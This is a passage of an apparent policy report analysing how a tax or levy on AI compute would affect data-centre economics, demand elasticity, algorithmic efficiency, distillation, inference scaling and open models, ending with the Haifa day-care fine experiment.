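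The Cato Institute's warning about Senator Wyden's tax, *Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel, 2026), starts from a Tax Foundation model of an established $1 billion data centre in 12 places. The data centre has $220 million a year in revenue and a 15 per cent margin, so its profit before tax is $33 million. Existing federal, state and local taxes take 24 per cent of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80 per cent in Santa Clara County, California, mostly through taxes on property and electricity.

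Michel then added a 3 per cent tax on revenue, which comes to $6.6 million, or 20 per cent of the profit. The total rate rises to 44 per cent in Charlotte and 100 per cent in Santa Clara. With a profit margin of 10 per cent instead of 15, four of the 12 places have total rates above 100 per cent and eight have rates above 90 per cent.

These figures assume that the operator cannot raise its prices. If it could charge customers 3.1 per cent more without losing any business, its profit would not change. That seems plausible while data-centre space is scarce, though it would be harder for an operator with long fixed-price contracts or untaxed foreign competitors. Michel's calculation also leaves out any saving on profits tax. If the operator could deduct the levy from its taxable profit at the federal rate of 21 per cent, the net cost would be $5.2 million and the total in Santa Clara would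 be about 96 per cent. Santa Clara is the extreme case among the 12, and much more of its high total comes from existing taxes than from the levy.

Michel's more important point is that a tax on revenue might hurt smaller companies most, even though Wyden wants it to fall mainly on the hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers have the highest margins, the tax would take a larger share of their smaller rivals' profit. Some of those rivals might close or sell to the larger companies, which would leave the industry more concentrated without necessarily slowing it.

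None of this is a strong objection to a levy that only pays for oversight. A levy of 0.014 per cent would raise $100 million a year. The owner of Michel's $1 billion data centre would pay about $137,000, or 0.4 per cent of one year's profit, once, when it built and equipped the site.

### Developers that depend on outside money

Even very large companies now have little cash to spare. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow (the money left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment) over the twelve months to September, 70 per cent less than a year earlier. If they went on buying as planned, a 2 per cent levy on $730 billion would cost them $14.6 billion, almost a quarter of their free cash flow. A 10 per cent levy would cost $73 billion, which is more than their entire free cash flow.

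They would then have to borrow, sell shares or buy less. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX already spent more on investment than their operations brought in, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some technology companies are looking to borrow or raise more. Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because investors worried about this spending. In such a market, a small levy could have a disproportionately large effect. But it could have almost no effect if investors remained eager to fund growth.

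The formula can show how much outside finance might matter. Suppose a developer has raised $50 billion to spend on compute and cannot raise more. With a 10 per cent levy, it can buy $45.5 billion of compute at pre-tax prices. It spends the same total at any rate, so its elasticity is 1. Now suppose the levy also makes investors more cautious, so that they provide only $45 billion. The developer can then buy $40.9 billion of compute, 18 per cent less than it planned. Its elasticity is about 2.1, and the delay is 45 days instead of 22.

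Because finance is limited, very high rates may also cut compute use by more than the formula predicts. Delaying development by a year might then take a levy lower than the 2,400 per cent that an elasticity of 0.5 implies.

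## How developers have responded to dear or scarce compute

No government has charged a compute levy high enough to slow AI developers. But compute has been expensive for years, prices rose sharply in 2026, and Chinese developers have had to work without the best chips. Developers' responses to these conditions give some idea of the elasticity of demand for compute, and the effect of a high levy depends on that elasticity.

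### Nvidia's mark-up

Buyers of AI chips already pay far more than the chips cost to make. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold) was 74.8 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Each dollar of sales therefore cost Nvidia 25.2 cents in goods, a mark-up of 297 per cent (74.8/25.2). For the buyer, this is much like buying the chips at cost and paying a levy of about 300 per cent.

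Orders kept growing all the same. The table combines the latest quarter with the two earlier ones that NVIDIA (2025) reported.

| Quarter ending in October | Gross margin | Mark-up over cost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 74.6% | 294% | $35.1 billion |
| 2025 | 73.4% | 276% | $57.0 billion |
| 2026 | 74.8% | 297% | $115.8 billion |

A 300 per cent levy might still slow some developers. Nvidia's mark-up hardly changed while its revenue more than tripled, so the growth must have come from something else, such as better models and more customers. Nobody knows how many chips developers would have bought at a quarter of the price. Nvidia might not have been able to supply them anyway. Its chief executive said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) were sold out.

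By a textbook rule, a seller that maximises its profit sets a price at which its margin equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. Nvidia's margin of 0.748 therefore implies an elasticity of roughly 1.34. If demand were less elastic than that, Nvidia could earn more by selling fewer chips at a higher price. But Nvidia may charge less than buyers would pay, to keep them from switching to other suppliers, in which case the elasticity could be lower. The estimate also applies only to Nvidia's chips. Buyers can switch to a rival's chips if Nvidia raises its price, so demand for AI chips as a whole should be less elastic.

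The biggest buyers of AI chips are already moving some of their spending away from Nvidia. *The Tax You’re Paying on a Chip You Never Bought* (2026) describes how Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all designed their own chips to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Analysts it cites estimate that this saves 40 to 65 per cent of the total cost of owning and running the hardware.

A levy on every AI chip would stop developers from avoiding it by making their own, but only if it charged the same for equally powerful chips. A 10 per cent levy on the price of bought chips and the production cost of in-house ones, for example, would add $4,000 to a $40,000 Nvidia chip but $1,500 to an equally powerful in-house chip that cost $15,000 to make. This would increase the saving from making chips in-house by $2,500. A fixed charge per unit of computing power would avoid this problem.

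### The shortage of 2026

Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal report from April 2026, reports that renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48 per cent more than two months earlier. By October, rents had risen since January by 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

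Chip rents moved unevenly. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report, rents for most chips fell in the first quarter, and those for the B200 and H100 were at one point about 23 per cent below their January level. This is hard to reconcile with the steep rise in Blackwell rents by early April, although both accounts rely on the same data firm, Ornn.

Memory chips became more expensive too. The investor Tunguz (2026) reported in August that the price of HBM3e, a fast memory used in AI chips, had risen by 20 per cent, and that forecasters expected its successor to double in price. *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* (The New Indian Express) reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and now has a list price of $16,000.

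Developers responded mainly by cutting products and limiting how much customers could use. OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was also passing up other projects because it lacked compute. Anthropic limited how many tokens customers could use on weekday mornings, Pacific time. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) also reports that GitHub capped the use of its coding assistant and that OpenAI began charging business users of its coding tool by the token instead of by the message.

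Neither Hindustan Times nor The Decoder names a developer that delayed, shrank or moved a training run because compute had become expensive, though Friar's abandoned projects could include some research. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model, but *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) attributes the delay to security concerns.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the shortage did not fall mainly on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Meanwhile, Anthropic was turning paying customers away at busy hours. The accounts do not show how much more research it would have done with cheaper chips. But if other developers have the same priorities,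 a levy on all compute would reduce the use of finished models before it slowed the development of new ones. Unlike the shortage, a levy on R&D compute alone would give developers a reason to cut research first.

### Why the price rises are a poor test of a levy

The shortage came from rising demand. Customers of OpenAI's API used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March 2026. Fortune (2026) also gives excessive demand as the main reason chips became more expensive. When demand pushes up the price, purchases rise too, which hides the effect of the price alone on purchases.

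Suppose developers would buy twice as much compute as last year at any given price, the price elasticity of demand is 1, and the price rises by 25 per cent. Purchases then grow by 60 per cent, since 2/1.25 is 1.6. An observer who saw price and purchases rise together might infer that price does not matter, but purchases are a fifth lower than they would have been without the price rise.

Price rises also differ from levies in who receives the money. When a shortage raises prices, Nvidia can use the profits to obtain more chips, which speeds up the growth of supply. Its commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. A levy could slow the growth of supply by taking some of that money out of the industry.

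Small buyers may have felt the shortage most. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 per cent in late 2025 and asked smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, while large technology companies could rely on long-term agreements. Nvidia's sales give no sign that smaller buyers gave up, however. Sales to AI cloud companies and to industrial and enterprise customers grew by 195 per cent in the year to October 2026, compared with 71 per cent for hyperscalers. Some of those cloud companies rent their chips to frontier developers, so the difference is weak evidence of who used them.

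### Contracts that delay the response

A developer that has already promised to pay for compute can't easily buy less when the price rises. In September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, and about 80 per cent of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A higher price would therefore have little immediate effect on about $414 billion of that spending.

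Once a developer has contracted for compute, the effect of a levy would depend on whether it is charged on the contract or on actual use. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $2 an hour for a chip, even when the chip is idle. If the levy is due on the contract, leaving the chip idle saves nothing, so the developer keeps using it. If the levy is 20 cents for each hour of use, the developer will switch the chip off only when the work is worth less than 20 cents an hour. Even a 100 per cent levy on use would stop only work worth less than $2 an hour. Either levy could matter much more when the developer next decides whether to sign a contract.

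### Limits and tax breaks in one place

US export controls resemble a very high price on the best chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, although the US government has changed the limits several times. A Chinese developer whose supplier cannot get a licence cannot legally buy those chips at any price. It can still use older stock, chips made in China or chips rented abroad, so compute remains available to it at a high effective price.

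DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips, to comply with the first version of the US export rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them. They also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which is faster and takes less memory, and designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each token.

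DeepSeek reported that its final training run used 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. A 400 per cent levy would have added about $22 million to the cost of the run, which a well-funded company could have paid. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips, and had never been money. A limit on the quantity of compute could constrain such a developer even if a very high price would not.

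The controls can't be used to estimate an elasticity, because there is no single price to compare with the fall in purchases. Their effect is also hard to isolate, because over the same period China supported its own chip-makers, the US rules changed, and developers with plenty of chips were also trying to save compute. DeepSeek would have had reasons to do so even without the controls. The controls also applied to only one side of the race, so they may have changed who was ahead more than how fast the whole field moved.

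State tax breaks pose a similar problem. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, which has the opposite effect to a levy. If the state ended the exemption, builders might build in Ohio instead.

Suppose a 5 per cent rise in costs in one state halves data-centre construction there, and all the lost projects go to neighbouring states. The elasticity of construction with respect to cost is then about 14 for the state and zero for the country. A study that counted data centres only in that state would therefore greatly overstate how much a national levy would reduce building. To measure the effect on total building, a researcher would have to track where the lost projects went.

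### Estimates of elasticity

The available estimates concern tokens, not chips or training compute. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can buy the same open model from several providers at different prices. Comparing these prices helps separate the effect of price from that of model quality.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 from a simple comparison across all the models. This is too low, because better models attract more users and also cost more. The estimate rose to 1.08 when they compared providers of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity. The margin of error on the last estimate is roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

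That still overstates the response to a levy that every provider pays. OpenRouter customers can buy the identical model from another provider if one charges too much, and OpenRouter's software often makes the switch automatically. A common levy would leave no cheaper provider to switch to. Demirer and colleagues expect the short-run elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, found a much weaker relationship. Across models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. This is probably too low, again because better models cost more. Businesses with critical tasks paid high prices, while hobbyists moved to cheap models. The market-wide elasticity for tokens probably lies between 0.06 and the other estimate of 1.1, which is likely to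 be too high.

Demand for inference compute should be less elastic than demand for tokens, because compute is only part of what customers pay for. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent less than $3 billion, or at most 18 per cent of revenue, on the compute that served customers. If it passed on a 10 per cent levy on that compute in full, its prices would rise by up to 1.8 per cent. If demand for tokens had an elasticity of 1, customers would buy up to 1.8 per cent fewer, so the elasticity of demand for inference compute would be about 0.18. It would be higher if Anthropic also used less compute per token in response to the levy.

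Customers appear to respond more over several years. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), by the investment firm Wing, argues that a tenfold fall in the price of AI caused demand to rise more than tenfold, which would mean an elasticity above 1. Wing admits that its figures mix revenue, orders and tokens and do not measure elasticity. The models also improved greatly in those years, so some of the growth would have happened without any price cut. *Elastic Expectations* (2026), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, observed that high inference costs were pushing customers towards cheaper models and more efficient ways of working.

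### What range is plausible

This evidence fits an elasticity between 0 and 1 for the first year or two of a levy on all compute, probably in the lower half of that range. Contracts fix much of what developers spend, and customers can ration their use only to a limited extent. Supply is also slow to change. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that companies along the supply chain are investing far less in new capacity than the hyperscalers that buy from them. While chips remain scarce, sellers might absorb much of the levy, as in the fixed-supply case, which would give developers even less reason to cut back.

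An elasticity between 0.5 and 2 seems plausible after several years, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. By then contracts will have expired, engineers will have rewritten software to save compute, and customers will have redesigned products that use many tokens. Chip companies that earned less because of the levy may also have built fewer factories. But developers that believe they are competing for an enormous prize might keep paying, which could keep the elasticity near the bottom of the range.

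How much a levy slows development depends heavily on the elasticity of demand for compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 100 per cent levy with an elasticity of 0.2 cuts compute by 13 per cent and delays development by about a month. With an elasticity of 2, the same levy cuts compute by 75 per cent and delays development by more than ten months. A government that judged the levy by its first year might decide the rate was too low and raise it just as the slower responses began.

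## How far efficiency, distillation and inference can replace taxed compute

Given a few years, a developer can use less taxed compute and still get the capability it wants. It can find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. It can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, which is called distillation. Or it can use less compute in training and let the model compute for longer each time someone uses it, which is called inference scaling. In the statistics, all of these would look like a high elasticity of demand for compute, so a government could see purchases fall sharply and wrongly conclude that it had slowed development.

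### The same capability from less compute

Researchers measure efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 tests of how well language models predict text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The often-quoted efficiency gain of about three times a year comes from this estimate.

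Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, and assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained the models of each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

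exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is based on only 12 Llama models. The factor is 4 with the *k* of Llama 2 alone and 20 with that of Llama 3.1, and the margins of error range from 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives much higher figures. MIRI favours strict limits on AI development. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. But the rates for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

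The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI also counts gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. MIRI measures how fast developers match a capability that someone else has already reached, and it includes distilled models, which the 2025 study leaves out. Newer models have also had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many use more compute per answer. Part of MIRI's efficiency gain therefore comes from distillation and inference scaling, so multiplying the gains from efficiency, distillation and inference together would count some of the savings twice.

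The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year for improvements in training efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of the evidence, gives a best guess of 10 times a year when all training compute is counted, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

Suppose a government taxes every operation in training runs larger than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and some dangerous capability now takes a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the tax on that capability halves after ln 2/ln *g* years. The run drops below the threshold and is no longer taxed after ln 10/ln *g* years.

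| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tax on the capability halves after | Capability escapes the threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |

*The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a government cannot keep lowering the threshold forever, because as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, developers can train one on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, controls on compute would probably stop working, and tax collectors would have as little chance as inspectors of finding the card.

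Efficiency reduces the revenue much less. So far, the leading developers have used their savings to build better models rather than to buy less compute, and the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Developers would therefore pay more tax each year to stay at the frontier, even though the tax on matching last year's models would fall. An oversight fee could keep raising money for as long as that growth lasted. A corrective levy would become less effective, because its purpose is to make a given capability arrive later. With an elasticity of 1, the delay from a 100 per cent levy falls from 3.1 months to 2.4 months if efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold.

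### How much of the gain depends on scale

Those delay estimates assume that efficiency improves at the same rate however much compute developers have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to see how much compute each had saved. Together, all the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

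Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. On Epoch AI's reading, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023, they estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more at larger scale. For models trained with little compute, the total gain was under 100-fold.

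If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions actually comes from growth in compute, and a levy that slowed that growth would slow the progress too. The delay from a 100 per cent levy would then be closer to the 5.2 months calculated for compute alone. But the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments leave out post-training and everything discovered since 2023. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that compute and software improved together throughout the period, which makes it hard to separate their effects in the historical record.

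Developers can also save compute by using better data, which a compute levy does not tax. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on every combination of the public training methods and public data sets of 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, partly because runs of up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP are too small to show gains that depend on scale. Patel and Han also think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text. But developers already spend billions of dollars on data, and a compute levy would make that spending more attractive.

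### Learning from a more expensive model

In distillation, a developer uses a large model, the teacher, to produce answers and trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate them. The student learns faster than it would from ordinary text because the answers are clean and suited to the task. An outsider can do this using only the text from a rival's paid service. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which hold more information than the text alone.

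DistilBERT, an early model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Published figures for a student's training compute usually leave out the teacher's, and a levy on each training run would not count it towards the student's bill either. Suppose the levy is 100 per cent and a teacher costs $500 million to train, so its developer owes another $500 million. A student that takes 3 per cent as much compute costs $15 million to train, and its developer owes another $15 million. If the teacher belongs to a rival or predates the levy, that $15 million is the only tax the student's developer pays to reach nearly the same capability.

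Developers near the frontier probably already use distillation, though they seldom disclose it. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI considers this less surprising if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, and sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its own o3 model from GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did, a levy on o3's training alone would miss much of the compute behind it. Distillation also makes models cheaper to run, because the distilled model is smaller than the one it learns from.

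Yet distillation alone does not push capabilities past the frontier, because a student model only gets close to its teacher, and somebody has to pay to train the teacher. A levy on the largest runs would still make each new level of capability more expensive for whoever reached it first, but would do little to stop others from following cheaply. It would tend to narrow the leader's lead, which in the model by Jensen and colleagues can tempt developers to neglect safety. The leader can make copying harder by restricting access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude.

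### The ceiling that open models set

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figure, the best of these models are about four months behind the frontier. A levy on training would not apply to models that already exist or that developers train in countries without the levy.

Open models also limit how heavily a government can tax AI use. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that companies will switch to a local open model once the tax on commercial AI is high enough. Suppose a company pays $10 for a million tokens from a closed model and could run an open one for $4. If it thinks the closed model's better answers are worth $9 more, it will pay up to $13, so the highest tax it will accept is 30 per cent. If open models improve until the difference is worth only $7,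 the highest tax falls to 10 per cent. With a higher tax, the company would switch, and the government would lose both the revenue and the slowdown in AI use it wanted.

A narrow tax has a lower ceiling than a broad one. A tax on tokens from closed models alone would push customers to cloud companies that sell access to open models. If those companies also paid, a customer would have to run the model itself or buy from abroad to avoid the tax. A levy on chips or electricity would also cover open models run anywhere in the taxing country. No customer would install its own servers to avoid an oversight fee of 0.1 per cent, which adds one cent to a $10 bill.

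Open developers often learn from frontier models, so a levy that delays the frontier could delay them too. Their four-month lag therefore wouldn't necessarily defeat a levy that delays the frontier by less than that. If open developers depended completely on frontier models, they would stay four months behind. A levy that delayed only closed developers by four months would let open developers catch up if they didn't depend on frontier models at all. Their actual dependence is probably somewhere in between.

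### Paying for answers instead of training

A model can often give a better answer if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first, or makes several attempts and picks the best. Once the model has learned to do this, it needs no extra training compute. But each further gain of the same size tends to take several times as many tokens as the one before.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer can cut the compute needed for each answer tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. More recent work covers parts of this trade-off but doesn't give a single rate. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute, but the reasoning models cost much more to run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic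 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model cost about the same per token but used so many more tokens that its answers cost more.

The older exchange rate shows how a levy on training alone would move spending to use, if the exchange works equally well in both directions. Let *T* be spending on training and *R* the spending on compute to run the model over its lifetime, for the same number of equally good answers. Then

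*R* = *KT*<sup>−*m*</sup>

where *K* is a constant. The exponent *m* is 1 if ten times as much inference replaces nine-tenths of the training compute, and 0.5 if it replaces 99 per cent. A developer that pays a levy *t* on training chooses *T* to minimise (1 + *t*)*T* + *R*, which makes

*T* proportional to (1 + *t*)<sup>−1/(1+*m*)</sup>

With a 100 per cent levy on training compute, a developer uses 29 per cent less of it when *m* is 1 and 37 per cent less when *m* is 0.5. Inference compute rises by 41 and 26 per cent respectively, and total compute rises by 5 or 6 per cent. The developer pays more to reach the same capability. In practice it would probably also accept a slightly weaker model, so the levy would still have some effect. A levy at the same rate on training and inference would remove the incentive to swap one for the other.

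Replacing training compute with inference compute works best for models that will be used lightly. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, and the developer could train it for $100 million if each answer then took ten times as much compute. Without a levy, this saves money only if running the original model over its lifetime would cost less than $100 million. A 100 per cent levy on training raises that limit to $200 million, and a 400 per cent levy raises it to $500 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users would spend far more than any of these amounts on running the model. A small group that wanted a few very good answers, perhaps for research or a cyberattack, would spend less, so a training levy would do least to slow that kind of use.

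Even without a levy, developers have already moved some of their effort away from pre-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. A levy on new pre-training runs would have raised nothing from those releases.

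Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because the model has to produce all those answers before it can learn from them. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* separates inference inside a training programme from inference for customers, and expects heavy use of inference for customers to weaken rules that rely on training compute. A tax authority would have to make the same distinction, and developers would have a reason to classify as much compute as they could as the untaxed kind. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says the usual count also leaves out distillation and the training of reward models, which grade other models' answers, though both contribute to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses monitoring inference compute as one way to keep up with these changes.

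A token tax has the opposite bias. It would charge the newer Qwen model more than its predecessor, although the newer one took far less compute to train. National Law Review similarly objects that less efficient models use many more tokens for the same task, so the tax a business pays depends on which model it chooses. Charging more for heavier token use would be an advantage for a government that wanted to discourage inference scaling. But the price of a given level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, and a percentage tax on tokens falls with it.

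Inference scaling makes open models less of a threat to the levy. If a difficult task needs thousands of dollars of compute, downloading the model for free saves little. The user still needs chips and electricity, which a government can tax. GovAI similarly expects heavy inference to make open weights somewhat less important.

### Would a levy speed up efficiency research?

When an input becomes more expensive, inventors have more reason to look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), the classic study, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that inventors patented more energy technology when energy prices rose. They also patented more when earlier inventions gave them better ideas to build on.

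DeepSeek's savings under export controls suggest that engineers respond to scarcity, and a high compute levy could have a similar effect. An oversight fee of 0.1 per cent would hardly add to the incentive to save compute, because chip buyers already pay Nvidia about four times what its goods cost to make.

For a corrective levy, even a small effect on research would compound. Suppose a levy halves the compute developers use, and efficiency would triple each year without it. If the levy raises that yearly gain to 3.5-fold, developers catch up to where they would have been after four and a half years. If it lowers the gain to 2.5-fold, they fall behind by another factor of two in less than four years, and the delay keeps growing.

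Faster efficiency research would probably increase the risk if the danger comes from wide access to powerful models. New methods spread through papers and staff who change jobs, and they still work after a government repeals the levy. Developers could then return to their old amount of compute with better methods, causing a sudden jump in capability. felipecalerof calls this stored-up progress an overhang and argues that any limit becomes harder to enforce as the overhang grows, because reaching the forbidden capability gets cheaper. More efficient methods could also let safety researchers with small budgets run more experiments, but they would help only with work that a lack of compute was holding back, and they would help everyone else too.

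The best argument against efficiency replacing taxed compute is that efficiency research itself needs compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", and developers find that out only by paying for large runs. Reasoning training would probably have seemed a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most past discoveries would not have happened if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers would have skipped the trial and error behind them and spent their time on small adjustments of no lasting value.

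That last claim is hard to test, and not all efficiency research is expensive. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed can finish the largest run in Patel and Han's experiments in about seven hours, which costs $14 at $2 an hour. A 400 per cent levy would add $56. Researchers could also get better at predicting large runs from small ones, or use methods that need fewer experiments, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests.

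A levy would thus make large-scale tests much more expensive but barely change the cost of small ones. It would probably slow the discoveries that matter most at the frontier and lead researchers to put more effort into data and small models. That would help a government worried mainly about a few leading companies, but not one worried mainly about how many people could build a dangerous model.

### Which routes escape which tax

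Developers have the fewest ways to avoid a levy on AI chips, because training, distillation and inference all need chips. But they can still get more out of each chip. In the table, the levy applies in one country, and "partly" means the developer still pays, but less for the same capability.

| Tax base | Efficient training escapes? | Distillation escapes? | Inference scaling escapes? | Open models escape? |
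|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Partly; fully below a threshold | Mostly; the student's own run is small | Yes | Yes, once trained |
| AI chips | Partly | Partly | No | Only on chips bought abroad or before the levy |
| Data-centre revenue | Partly | Partly | Only on a company's own machines | On the user's own machines |
| Data-centre electricity | Partly | Partly | No | On sites too small to be taxed |
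| Tokens sold | Yes; training is untaxed | Yes, except for answers bought from the teacher | Only when a developer uses its own model | On the user's own machines |

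## Whether a small charge deters, does nothing or gives permission

A levy of 0.1 per cent would be too small for a developer to bother avoiding, and would delay development by only a few hours under the formulas used so far. Those formulas include only the effect of a higher price. Experiments on small charges suggest that the price is sometimes the least important part. A five-cent tax in one county halved the share of shoppers who took a disposable bag. A fine of less than three dollars at a group of day-care centres led parents to arrive late more often.

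### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. Their contracts did not specify what would happen if parents came late, and in practice a teacher waited with the child.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres continued without a fine. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, and the monthly fee for a child was 1,400 shekels. The fines went on the monthly bill and the owner kept the money, so the teachers who stayed late got nothing extra. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

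The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, worked out from the published counts.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

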